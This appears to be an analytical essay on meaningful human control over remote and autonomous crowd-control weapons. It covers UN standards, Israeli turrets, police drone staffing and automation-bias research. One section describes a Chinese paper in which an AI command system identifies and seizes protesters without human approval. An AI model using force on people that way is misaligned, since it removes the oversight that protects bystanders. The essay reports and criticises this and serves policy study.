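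Judging is the step an operator can most easily lose, even if nobody decides to remove it. If the cue reads "stone-thrower", the label already contains a judgment, but the operator who approves it may think they are only confirming a location. The operator then controls only the approval and the release. Whoever chose the training images and the threshold has in effect made the judgment in advance.

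The US delegation to UN talks on autonomous weapons said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" that the weapon recommends exercises little judgment, if any. It added that automation can also be a way of carrying out human judgment. The argument suited American policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force and avoids the word "control" as too restrictive. It is still a useful concession from a government that builds such weapons, because it means that a human pressing the button is very weak evidence of human judgment.

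### What the operator needs

To make a real decision, an operator first needs time. They have to read the alert, find the person in the video, look at the person's hands and at the people nearby, and consider a milder response, all of which takes longer than recognising a red box on the screen. A fixed minimum time would make little sense, because a man sitting alone on a wall takes less study than a scuffle.

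The operator also needs information that did not come from the software, such as a live picture good enough to show when the software's label is wrong. A confidence score or written explanation from the same program does not meet this need.

An operator should understand the system as well as see the scene. They should know that a tracker can mix up two people who cross paths, and how often its alerts have been wrong at the drone's current height and in similar light. Otherwise they cannot tell which cues to double-check.

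Finally, the operator must be able to refuse, which takes both the technical power to stop the aircraft or call off the shot in time and the authority to use that power. Most junior soldiers with a working abort button would soon stop using it if their commander wanted a written explanation for every refusal and none for any approval.

Having more of one condition does not make up for lacking another. An operator who has no right to refuse can only watch, however good the video is, and an operator with full authority still has to guess if there is no video. Experiments on reliance show that even when all the conditions are met, an operator may defer to the machine, so the conditions make real control possible but do not guarantee it.

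Human Rights Watch groups similar requirements into decision-making, technological and operational components. The decision-making component includes the operator's understanding of how the system works. The technological component covers predictability, reliability and the operator's ability to intervene. The operational component limits where and for how long the system works and what kinds of target it may engage. These limits matter for policing because they apply before any cue appears. A commander who authorises a drone for one street and one hour has thought about that street, whereas a weapon that covers a neighbourhood all year depends on whoever is on shift.

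In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract account, drawing on theories of free will and moral responsibility. They set two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Suppose a police chief wants gas used only against people who throw petrol bombs, and never near children. A system that releases gas in response to raised arms fails this condition even if it works as programmed, because it would not hold back when a family walks into the square.

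The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. The condition is not met if the engineer understands the detector but knows nothing about its use on crowds, while the operator knows the crowd but thinks the detector never errs.

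This account is stricter than the language of loops because blind approval by a human is not enough. It is also looser because it does not require a human decision at the moment of release, so a weapon with no approving operator could in principle pass. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on autonomous weapons systems that target people, however well they perform, because it believes that reducing a person to sensor data violates their dignity. The disagreement is over whether a human decision about each target has value in itself or only because it prevents mistakes. Better software could eventually resolve the worry about mistakes, but not the objection based on dignity.

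### The UN texts on weapons at protests

Heyns raised the issue of police drones before the General Assembly in October 2014. Police must use the minimum force required, and he warned that a human controlling an armed drone from a distance "can hardly" do so (Common Dreams, 2014). He also asked who is responsible if things go wrong when officers are less personally involved.

Two years later he and Maina Kiai, then the special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, presented the UN Human Rights Council with a joint report on the management of protests. They noted that remote-controlled weapons were becoming available for policing assemblies and urged great caution. Where police use advanced technology, they wrote, an officer must "remain personally in control" whenever force is delivered or released. They recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons systems "that require no meaningful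 human control", and did not limit this to lethal systems.

The wording about personal control rules out a weapon that fires on its own. But delivery and release are the last steps in the sequence, so an agency could claim to comply by giving an officer control of the trigger and leaving every earlier step to software. The other recommendations make that reading harder to defend, since they also call for a clear command structure, records of commanders' decisions and an independent assessment of equipment before purchase.

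The UN Human Rights Committee is a body of independent experts that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights. Its interpretations carry authority but do not bind states as the treaty does. In paragraph 95 of General Comment 37 on peaceful assembly (2020), the Committee holds the state "fully responsible" for any remotely controlled weapons system it uses during an assembly, and warns that such weapons may escalate tensions. It also bars the use of fully autonomous weapons systems for law enforcement at assemblies where they can use lethal force on participants "without meaningful human intervention once a system has been deployed".

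An earlier draft covered more than the final text, which names only lethal force. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record (partial) of the 3684th meeting* (2019), the text before the experts that November covered "lethal or less-lethal force". Heyns, who was drafting the comment, explained that he had inserted the word "meaningful" before "human intervention". He said the text did not bar drones, which might be tolerable in a hostage-taking, but reported strong opposition to dropping tear gas on assemblies from helicopters. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes the First Reading of Its Draft General Comment* (2019) records that the experts agreed the ban should reach less-lethal systems, even though none was yet available.

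That change leaves a gap in the ban where police technology is developing fastest. Read literally, the ban doesn't cover a robot that fires nets or tear gas at protesters on its own. A lawyer could respond that less-lethal weapons sometimes kill, and that the paragraph cites Kiai and Heyns's broader recommendation in a footnote. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on a footnote to restore words that the committee left out.

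### How an approval button changes the category

Most definitions call a weapons system autonomous if it can engage a target without a further human decision. Human Rights Watch describes such a system as firing "without approval of or review by a human operator", and the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive refers to weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. A weapon that finds, follows and aims at a person by itself but waits for someone to press a button before it fires therefore falls outside these definitions.

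An inspector can check whether a weapon waits for a human command, but can't tell from the hardware how well the operator thinks before giving one. That is a good reason to define autonomous weapons by whether they wait for a command. But a maker can then take a weapon out of the category by adding a button, even if the operator will press it every time. Under this definition, rules that apply only to autonomous weapons systems will miss most of the armed drones and turrets that police and soldiers use on civilians today.

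Human Rights Watch's proposed treaty would partly address this through a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, in policing as well as war. The duty covers what people do with a weapon, so it would apply whatever the weapon's category. The American directive's requirement of human judgment also covers semi-autonomous weapons, but the directive is a Pentagon policy and doesn't govern a sheriff's office or the Border Patrol.

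### The turrets in Hebron and Al-Aroub

In 2022 the Israeli army installed remote-controlled turrets at a checkpoint in Hebron and on a guard tower above the crowded Al-Aroub refugee camp, both in the occupied West Bank. The turrets fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*, an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times, describes soldiers inside the tower who fire at selected targets by pressing a button. The maker, the Israeli company Smart Shooter, supplies software that tracks the target.

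Michal Mor, chief executive of the company that makes the guns, said they "always have a man in the loop" who decides on the legitimate target. By Mor's account, a soldier can watch particular people in a crowd and lock the turret onto a particular part of the body. The system fires only after it has calculated for wind, distance and speed. Mor also told Min, in *Israel deploys AI-powered robot guns that can track targets*, that when the soldier presses the trigger, the system releases the round only on the locked target and ensures that no bystander can be hit.

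The soldier selects the target, judges whether to shoot and approves the shot, while the software chooses when to fire. This unusual division is a harder test of Kiai and Heyns's rule than a simple remote-controlled gun would be, because a person may drop the stone or raise their hands between the trigger press and the shot. Whether the soldier is still "personally in control" during that interval depends on how long it can last and whether letting go of the trigger cancels the shot.

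Kamal Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old from the camp, told Min that a soldier who sees a little boy "presses a button or something and it fires by itself". His account is close to the mechanism Mor describes, though it seems to contradict the company. Residents also say the guns fire without warning, faster than soldiers do, and have repeatedly covered the hillside in gas. A shopkeeper said people there keep their doors and windows shut.

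Those accounts bear on the promise about bystanders, which could sometimes be true of sponge rounds but cannot be true of tear gas, because the gas drifts into houses wherever it is aimed. Issa Amro, an activist in Hebron, told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that hundreds of people pass the turret there, so any failure could affect many of them, according to The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians*.

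The army said that the system reduces inaccurate fire, lets soldiers aim at "less sensitive" parts of the body and improves supervision of soldiers. Some of this is credible, because a soldier behind a wall is in less danger than one in the street and can wait longer before firing, and a commander can in principle watch the same screen. But the army published no hit rates, injury counts or figures for how often soldiers decided against firing, so outsiders can only compare its account with the residents'. On that evidence, the turrets probably give soldiers real control over whom they aim a sponge round at but very little over whom the gas reaches.

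The army called the installation a trial. It told Haaretz that the remote-controlled systems were for approved means of crowd dispersal, not live fire, according to Vice's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank*. An order can change that limit on ammunition. Lappin reports in *Smart Shooter announces lightweight remote weapon station* that the company presented its remote station, the Smash Hopper, at launch as a way to fire an assault rifle from a safe distance, with automated target detection and a link to command systems. The turrets in the West Bank may be a different model. If they have automated detection, software also helps detect targets, and Mor's description of the soldier's role is less complete than it sounds.

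In June 2023, Human Rights Watch (2023) still listed the turrets, which it said were in Hebron and Bethlehem, among Israel's recent steps towards autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether they are operating today. Smart Shooter's business with the army has continued. *Smart Shooter to supply drone-intercept systems* (Israel National News) reports that in 2026 the Defense Ministry ordered Smash Hopper systems, spare parts and services for about 6.7 million shekels, with options that could bring the total to 14.6 million. The company recommends the Smash Hopper for urban operations and border protection as well as for shooting down drones.

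### Guns and drones at borders

Some countries already guard borders with fixed, remote-controlled guns. Israel has mounted machine guns along the Gaza fence, which soldiers fire from control rooms, and South Korea has used such guns on its border with the North. In a strip that nobody may enter, an army can treat a person's mere presence as the reason to shoot. Detecting someone then largely settles the decision to fire, and the human operator can add little judgment unless they can see that the figure is a child, a farmer or a defector with raised hands.

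Brinc, an American start-up, proposed a "Wall of Drones" for the US border with Mexico. In a promotional video from 2018, which The Intercept obtained, its founder, Blake Resnick, stands in the desert at the border beside a metal box covered in solar panels. Each box was to hold a small quadcopter with thermal cameras, software for detecting humans and a stun gun. When a drone found a "suspicious" person, it would connect a Border Patrol agent, who would question them through a loudspeaker. In the video, an actor playing a migrant named José refuses to show identification, points a gun at the drone and walks away, and the drone shoots him in the back with a Taser.

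The software would have noticed the person and selected them as suspicious before the agent saw anything. The agent's conversation with the person is the best feature of the design, since it yields information that no detector has. But it can easily fail. Human Rights Watch points out that people may not know how to behave in front of a machine and may show fear that looks like a threat. A migrant also may not share a language with the agent. In the film, José is shot as he is leaving, having threatened only a drone, and it is unclear whether the agent or the software fires.

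A complete wall would have made the agent's position worse, because it would have meant hundreds or thousands of drones, each able to call an agent whenever it detected someone. With many calls waiting, an agent would have had to rely on the software's ranking to decide whom to speak to first. Brinc's patent also described checking faces against a State Department database and listed other possible weapons, including tear gas, rubber bullets and sponge grenades.

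None of this was ever in service. Resnick told The Intercept that the video was "faked", that Brinc never built a drone with a working Taser and that the actor was hit by a dart fired with compressed gas, without high voltage. He called it "deeply regrettable" and the technology unethical, and said the company had dropped the technology in 2018 and would not sell armed drones. He also acknowledged early talks with a few possible buyers. The Wall of Drones is therefore evidence of what a company thought a border agency might want, but not of how such a system would perform.

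### One pilot and four drones

American police drones carry no weapons, but their staffing is the clearest current example of how many ways one person's attention can be divided. *Two operators fly 8 drones at once*, from the drone maker Skydio, describes a demonstration in which two former police officers operated eight drones, sending them out in response to calls about a suspicious person, a stolen car and a burglary.

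*A New Air Traffic Control*, by Audronis and Abramovitz, explains that US rules forbid one pilot from flying several small drones at once without a waiver. In September 2025, Las Vegas police received approval for one pilot to oversee up to four drones. Early in 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration created a faster procedure, and twelve more agencies obtained approval, including police in New York City and San Francisco. In *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, Player and Stoltz, who work on regulation at Skydio, describe the pilot's new job as less "hands-on flight control" and more "orchestration". The pilot sees a map and each drone's live picture, can take over any of them with a click, and can order them all to pause or return.

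The regulator's main question was how a pilot can supervise several aircraft without making flights less safe, and Skydio's evidence addresses that question. Charlton reports in *Multi-Drone Operations* that the software had automatically kept aircraft apart more than 4,500 times by February 2026, with no reported failure. This is an impressive record on collisions, but it doesn't show whether a pilot watching four video feeds can tell a fight from a game, or notice that the tracker has moved to the wrong man.

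A pilot who watched four video feeds in turn, for 15 seconds each, would miss most 5-second events. If such an event happened at a random moment in one feed, the pilot would have a one in three chance of seeing any of it and a one in six chance of seeing all of it. Switching every two seconds would give the pilot a glimpse of most such events but never the whole of one, so a push followed by a punch could look like an unprovoked punch.

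Charlton accepts that "the model breaks" if each extra drone adds work faster than the software removes it, and that a waiver gives permission without making the operation safe. The first uses she proposes are mostly modest, such as sending a fresh drone to relieve one with a low battery. One pilot then has two aircraft but effectively only one scene to watch, so the ratio of drones to pilots exaggerates the burden. The burden would be much greater if one pilot had to watch four separate scenes.

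At a protest, the chain involves more people. IBTimes UK reports that a Los Angeles police lieutenant said drones go up at the incident commander's request and that officers are "looking for specific people". The department would not say who watches the footage during demonstrations. If the commander names a person, software follows them, the pilot glances at four screens and an armed officer receives a description by radio, then the commander, pilot and officer may each reasonably assume that someone else has checked.

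### A protest cleared without police

A Chinese research paper describes a process in which nearly every step runs without a human. Du Bo and colleagues at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, China's internal security force, published it in the journal *Command Control & Simulation*. The South China Morning Post brought it to wider attention in 2026, and other accounts rely on that newspaper's report.

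In the scenario, rumours of a coup draw a crowd to the central square of a large city, where it attacks government buildings. Unmanned units block the roads, identify and seize the main agitators, and cut off the internet. Everyone else then goes home. Kyunghyang Shinmun, a South Korean newspaper, notes that no police officer or soldier takes part on the ground. The city appears to represent Taipei after unification with China.

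Il Giornale's *Zero contatto fisico* describes drones, unmanned armoured vehicles and robot dogs that carry out reconnaissance, blockade, "cognitive warfare" and arrests under an AI command system. The arrest units carry mainly nets and Tasers, and they target agitators the system has identified beforehand. In this account, human supervisors stay elsewhere and set ethical limits for the machines but don't give tactical orders. TechRadar's *Robots are fighting wars and helping to quash riots* describes the human role slightly differently, as remote input to keep the robots from being too heavy-handed.

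A supervisor who can restrain a robot during the operation is on the loop, while one who only writes limits in advance is out of the loop by the time a net is fired. Neither approves each use of force, so such a system would meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapons system and fall under the prohibition that Kiai and Heyns recommended. But because its weapons are mainly nets and Tasers, its designers could argue that General Comment 37 does not forbid it.

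One expert in Beijing warned that misidentification could harm innocent people and raise serious questions about who is responsible. Today's trackers and violence detectors are weakest at telling an instigator from a panicking passer-by in a dense crowd, so the paper is best read as a statement of ambition.

Some of the hardware is nonetheless being exhibited. At a police technology fair in Jiangsu province in September 2026, an exhibitor presented a robot dog that fires a net when someone raises a knife at it. Tay (2026), in *How to catch a baddie*, reports that its makers trained it to respond on its own to more than 200 situations, including "suspicious" behaviour. Fan and Sun (2026), in *Intelligent unmanned counterterrorism equipment showcased at intl forum*, report that a counter-terrorism forum in China a month later featured robot dogs with firearms, and that a representative of the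 same armed-police university praised unmanned systems for their low cost and ability to work in swarms. They write that some of the equipment at the forum is already in operational use, but do not specify which. A robot that decides by itself to net a person with a knife does much less than a swarm that clears a square, but it acts without the human approval that every deployed system described above still requires.

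| Case | Who notices and selects? | Who judges and approves? | What releases the weapon? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebron and Al-Aroub turrets | Soldier, with tracking software | Soldier | Soldier presses, software times the shot | Deployed as a trial in 2022 |
| Wall of Drones | Software | Agent questions the person; final approval unclear | Drone, on a command of unclear origin | Staged video; never in service |
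| One pilot, several police drones | Callers, commanders, pilot and software | Officers on the ground | No weapon on the drone | Approved for some US agencies; eight drones with two operators demonstrated |
| Chinese armed-police paper | Software | Software, within human limits | Software | Proposed |

### Whether the standard is too vague to apply

Critics of meaningful human control object that "meaningful" is not clearly defined. Governments can all endorse the phrase while disagreeing about whether any particular weapon meets the standard, and an officer cannot look up how much control is enough. The objection is partly fair, since even supporters of the standard list different conditions. The American alternative, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no more precise.

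Firlej and Taeihagh reply by dividing the idea into parts that a rule-maker can specify. Direct control concerns how far the machine depends on a human, for example whether an operator can override it. Indirect control concerns how far people can trust the machine's performance, which they establish through testing, verification and training. The two can partly substitute for each other. If a well-tested target lock stays on the right person, the operator has less to check, but testing cannot determine whether shooting that person is justified.

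Police already work under standards that, like meaningful control, have no numerical values. Courts have defined "necessary" and "proportionate" case by case, and they can define meaningful control in the same way, by asking factual questions: how many seconds passed between the cue and the shot, what the operator could see, how many cues the operator had refused that month, and what happened to the operator afterwards. Legal duties of human oversight may one day require agencies to keep records of this information. Some cases would remain borderline, but the Chinese scenario would clearly fail the standard, as would an operator who approves every cue from a label alone.

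A harder objection is that the standard for machines is stricter than any applied to people. An officer in a riot is frightened, sees little through a visor and may have half a second to react. That officer also has poor control by the tests above. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who studies military technology, told the Associated Press that automated systems could reduce violence because they lack emotion and aim better. A drone pilot in a quiet room, with one good video feed and permission to wait, might judge better than the officer in the street.

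That is a sound argument for some uses of remote control, but it depends on the agency giving the pilot the picture and the time. The same technology makes it easy to do the opposite, by adding more drones per pilot and passing on cues without the video. Remote control can also easily remove an advantage that officers in the street have, which is that they know when their view through the visor is bad. A pilot who sees a clean box around the wrong person has no reason to hesitate.

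## How operators respond to automated cues

A drone pilot whose targeting software draws a box around the wrong person can still look again and hold fire. For decades, researchers have studied how often people overrule automated cues, first with cockpit alarms and simulated drones and more recently with simulated decisions to kill. The results vary widely. In one experiment, participants gave up their own judgment two thirds of the time when a machine randomly contradicted them. In another, army cadets followed wrong advice only about one time in twelve. The cadets could check the advice against a picture and the other participants could not, which probably explains much of the difference.

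### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it does not flag, despite other available evidence. It produces errors of commission, in which the operator acts on a wrong cue, for instance by firing a sponge round at a man marked as a stone-thrower when the video shows a telephone in his hand. It also produces errors of omission, in which the operator overlooks something, such as a child standing behind the man, because no alert appeared. A box on a screen can cause both errors at once because it draws the operator's eye to one figure and away from everyone else.

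Automation bias means deferring to software more than its record warrants, so an operator can follow a wrong cue without being biased. Suppose an operator judges correctly 70% of the time and the software 90%, their errors are independent, and there are only two equally likely answers. When they disagree, the software is right in about 79% of cases, so the operator should defer to it, even though it will sometimes be wrong. This deference is justified if the software is also 90% accurate in conditions like those the operator faces.

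Complacency is a failure of attention in which the operator stops checking because the system has been right for so long. An overloaded operator wants to check but has too many screens or too little time. Both problems can lead to the same person being shot, but they need different remedies. Reducing the number of drones an operator supervises from four to two helps an overloaded operator but may do nothing for a complacent one.

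### Alarms that cry wolf

In the early 2000s, the researcher Joachim Meyer proposed that operators react differently to a detector's false alarms and to its misses. He distinguished compliance, how operators respond to an alarm, from reliance, how they act when the system is silent. In his theory, false alarms should reduce compliance, so that operators respond late or not at all. Misses should reduce reliance, because operators then have to keep watching the raw data themselves, which takes attention from their other work.

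*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with the help of an automated aid. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of the failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. The researchers concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively independent.

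Another experiment from the same laboratory that year complicated this conclusion. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while monitoring a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge went out of its safe range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

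The aid that gave false alarms harmed performance more than the theory predicts. Students who used it tracked the target worse than those with the perfect aid even while the alarm was silent, so they had stopped relying on its silence too. They were also worse at spotting failures than students with no aid, and they still agreed with 35% of the false alarms. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, fits this pattern. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms in that study led people to look more at the raw gauges and less at their other tasks.

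In that experiment, 40 of the 72 alarms were genuine. In the invented crowd of 5,000 with ten stone-throwers, only about 9% of the flags were genuine, so operators might soon stop taking them seriously. That would protect bystanders but make the targeting aid useless. However, people learn to distrust an alarm only if they find out when it was false. The students' screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether they had been right, but an operator who drops gas on a group may never learn whether the flagged man had thrown anything.

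### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied what happens without that feedback. In their experiment, 135 students took part in a simulated drone campaign with 12 destinations. At each destination, the student saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the student could then change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

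The students did not know that the robot's advice was random. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and had told them that sparing real enemies would also lead to civilian deaths.

When the robot disagreed, students changed their identification in 58.3% of cases. Their first answers had been right 72.1% of the time, but only 53.8% of their final answers were right after a disagreement. In a second experiment, 423 adults online changed 67.3% of their identifications when contradicted, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Decisions about whether to fire changed at similar rates, 61.9% among the students and 66.7% online.

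People also became about 16 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement contained no information. Agreement from a second drone running the same software could reassure an operator in the same way.

The robot's appearance made little difference. The students deferred as much to a projected image as to a life-sized machine in the room. Online, people deferred to a talking humanoid in 67.9% of disagreements and to a plain device that showed its answer in a text box in 65.1%. A police targeting aid looks much more like the text box, so the small gap makes the experiment more relevant to policing than it might seem from its use of a talking robot.

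It is less clear than the title implies that the participants trusted the robot too much. If two judges make independent errors on a two-way choice and disagree exactly half the time, at least one of them must be guessing. A very attentive participant could have worked this out, but not whether the guesser was the robot or the participant. Participants' average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100, and those online rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to an adviser of unknown quality is not foolish for someone who feels close to guessing. Deferring still made the participants' decisions much worse, and a real operator with a new targeting aid may know just as little about its accuracy on a particular street in particular light.

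The participants also could not look again, because the symbol had disappeared. They were like an officer who hears "man in a grey hoodie, by the fountain" over the radio, and unlike a pilot with a clear live picture.

More reassuringly, people who first identified the target as civilian were less likely to change their minds than people who first identified it as an enemy. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that bad advice to harm someone may therefore be less persuasive than bad advice to hold back. The effect may be weaker with tear gas or sponge rounds, because an operator who thinks a weapon is harmless has less reason to resist advice to use it.

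### When people can check the advice

In a larger experiment, people could compare the machine's answer with a picture. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of its tail. They then received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether the adviser had finished testing.

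In rounds with advice, people changed their answer 23% of the time, more often when the task was harder and less often if they had done well during practice. With other factors held constant, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. A short course from a drone maker might therefore leave an officer more trusting than no course at all. The estimate for the most knowledgeable group rests on few people, as only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. These percentages also count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right.

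Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the picture contained enough information to show when the AI's advice was wrong. After adjustment for differences between the groups, cadets followed wrong advice in these rounds an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group.

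The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when it was still in training. It made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The young civilians barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

These are the best figures available on people training to use force, and they suggest that how much people defer to machines can vary. They do not establish that training caused the difference. Cadets are a selected group, and these volunteered for a little course credit. They took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians. They also did much better in practice, with 77% correct against the civilians' 52%, which is barely better than chance. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but neither factor predicted errors in that analysis, so the cause is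 still unknown.

The design could detect only errors of commission. Participants always gave their own answer before the advice arrived, so the researchers could not see what people miss when software flags nothing. The other identification experiments used the same order, but a targeting aid usually displays its box before the operator has formed any view. Real operators may therefore defer more than the participants did, because they have no earlier judgment to defend.

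### Distrust of machines

People also reject good advice. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when someone prefers their own judgment to an algorithm's despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. In the West Point comparison, cadets were better than civilians at resisting wrong AI advice, but both groups kept their own answer after correct advice in about 45% of the trials. Kahn and colleagues count this as aversion, though they caution that some of these people may simply have been sure of their first answer.

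Operators can contribute to fatal errors by overriding a correct automated system or by relying on a faulty one. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

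For police, wrongly rejecting a flag may let a stone-thrower go, or in a bad case someone with a petrol bomb, while wrongly accepting one hurts a person who did nothing. The Vincennes case supports taking a machine's output seriously when it is a reason not to fire, a use of targeting software that makers seldom advertise.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, found more suspicion than deference. Participants who received a robot's advice often questioned its moral authority, and one wrote that it "only sees the end goal". None mentioned following it blindly. This is evidence against deference, but it comes from participants' written accounts of their reasons, and someone swayed by a machine may sincerely believe that they reasoned their way to the same answer. People may also accept a computer's advice about where the enemy is while rejecting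 its advice about what is right, and a targeting aid gives the first kind.

### Two hours with four drones

The experiments described so far used short, separate decisions. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had 131 students each supervise four simulated drones for two hours. About every two minutes, the student received a picture of several tanks, in which software had drawn red squares around those it identified as hostile. Friendly tanks differed only slightly in shape. The student had 20 seconds to confirm or change the software's recommendation on whether to authorise a strike. Students also had to count symbols on maps, answer messages and watch for unidentified aircraft. The software was right 86.7% of the time for half the students and 60% of the time for the rest.

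Students with the less reliable software performed steadily on the strike decisions for about 45 minutes, then got worse over the next hour. They improved sharply in the last 15 minutes, when they could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. Students with the more reliable software declined less. In both groups, more pictures timed out unexamined after the first 45 minutes.

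On the strike decisions, students followed the software too much at the start and too little by the end, although the researchers had expected them to rely on it more as they tired. A possible explanation is that judging the software's advice took effort, and tired students stopped doing it. On this evidence, putting a fresh operator on shift does not by itself prevent automation bias, since the students deferred to the software most in the first hour.

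The students had too little to do and lost interest. They rated their workload at about 36 out of 100, so overload was not the problem either. Operators could realistically lose interest at protests too, where police drones may circle for hours before anything happens. But the students were not trained operators, and a threat to real people might have kept them more alert.

Operators may be unable to check automated decisions when several events happen at once. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed recordings of simulated search missions to 26 students in a drone software course. The drones changed course by themselves and displayed their reasons on the screen. In one recording, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to track it. Of the students, 83% could not understand or check all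 the simultaneous events, and the explanations meant to help them added to the overload. The students were only watching and had no weapon to manage.

### Whether operators feel responsible

An operator who feels that the decision is the machine's may have less reason to check it. Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's own actions the sense of agency. *Rethinking personhood and agency* notes that people can feel in control when they are not, and can be in control without feeling it, so the sense of agency is an unreliable guide to actual control.

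*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025) measured the sense of responsibility in military cadets who played drone operators. According to the study's preprint, the cadets decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk to bystanders. They reported less responsibility when they worked with either of the experiment's two AIs. However, an indirect measure showed that their sense of agency rose in morally difficult situations.

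A cadet may feel strongly that pressing the button was their own act and still hold the machine partly responsible for the decision. For policing, the reported feeling of responsibility probably matters more than the sense of having acted, because officers have to explain their decisions in reports and to investigators. The published summary does not establish whether cadets who felt less responsible also checked less carefully, so any link between that feeling and negligence is still a guess.

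### What distance does to perception

A remote operator sees the crowd through a camera and usually through software. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of research on drone swarms in emergencies, Longo (2026) points out that what such operators see has already been filtered, merged, scored and ranked. An officer on the street also sees only part of the scene, but can turn to look at the rest.

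The operator must choose between seeing detail and seeing context. From 60 metres directly overhead, a camera with a 60-degree view covers a strip about 69 metres wide, in which a hand is a few pixels. Zoomed in to 5 degrees, the same camera may show what the hand holds, but the strip is only about 5 metres wide. A man throwing a stone back at someone will then look like the attacker, because the person who threw it first is outside the picture.

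The rotors drown out most sound from the ground, so the operator may miss a warning shout, a plea to stop or the difference between chanting and screaming. A loudspeaker on the drone, like the one used in Chandigarh, does not by itself solve this problem because it only carries sound from the police to the people below.

Video delay matters more when a drone drops something, because people keep moving while it falls. If the video arrives half a second late and the operator immediately releases a gas canister from 30 metres, the canister takes about 2.5 seconds to fall and lands three seconds after the moment shown in the picture. In that time, someone running at 4 metres per second covers 12 metres, and a family may have run into the space where the canister lands.

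Enemark counts the operator's safety as a benefit, but it also removes a reason for caution, since a remote operator does not have to face the crowd's reaction. Participants in the experiments were all physically safe and mostly calm, and many still deferred to bad advice, so safety alone does not produce independent judgment. None of the experiments compared a remote operator with an officer on the street, and the size of these effects is unknown.

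### Training and interface design

The easiest remedy to defend is to reduce the effort it takes an operator to disagree with the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. A commander who demands written reasons only when operators reject a cue creates this kind of extra effort.

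Agrawal and Cleland-Huang redesigned their screen to show the picture behind each alert beside the explanation, so the operator no longer had to search for it. They also showed the full explanation only when the drone's confidence was low. This reduces clutter, but the operator gets the least help when the software is wrong and its confidence is high, such as when it labels a telephone a stone with a confidence of 0.95.

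A system that can detect when it is likely to be wrong would avoid some of this trouble. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* compared two image classifiers that were both right 80% of the time, one of which was better at identifying when it needed human help. In the first round, participants trusted that one about 34% more, relied on it less when it was wrong, and intervened less when it was right. Each round had only eight participants, so the result is promising but may not replicate.

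Kahn and colleagues cite research in which designs that pushed people to verify a system's output worked best, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. Trust can also depend on things other than accuracy. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, 32 people guided simulated aircraft with advice from an AI, and its apparent rank and human likeness affected how much they trusted it. A maker could therefore raise officers' trust in a targeting aid without making it more accurate.

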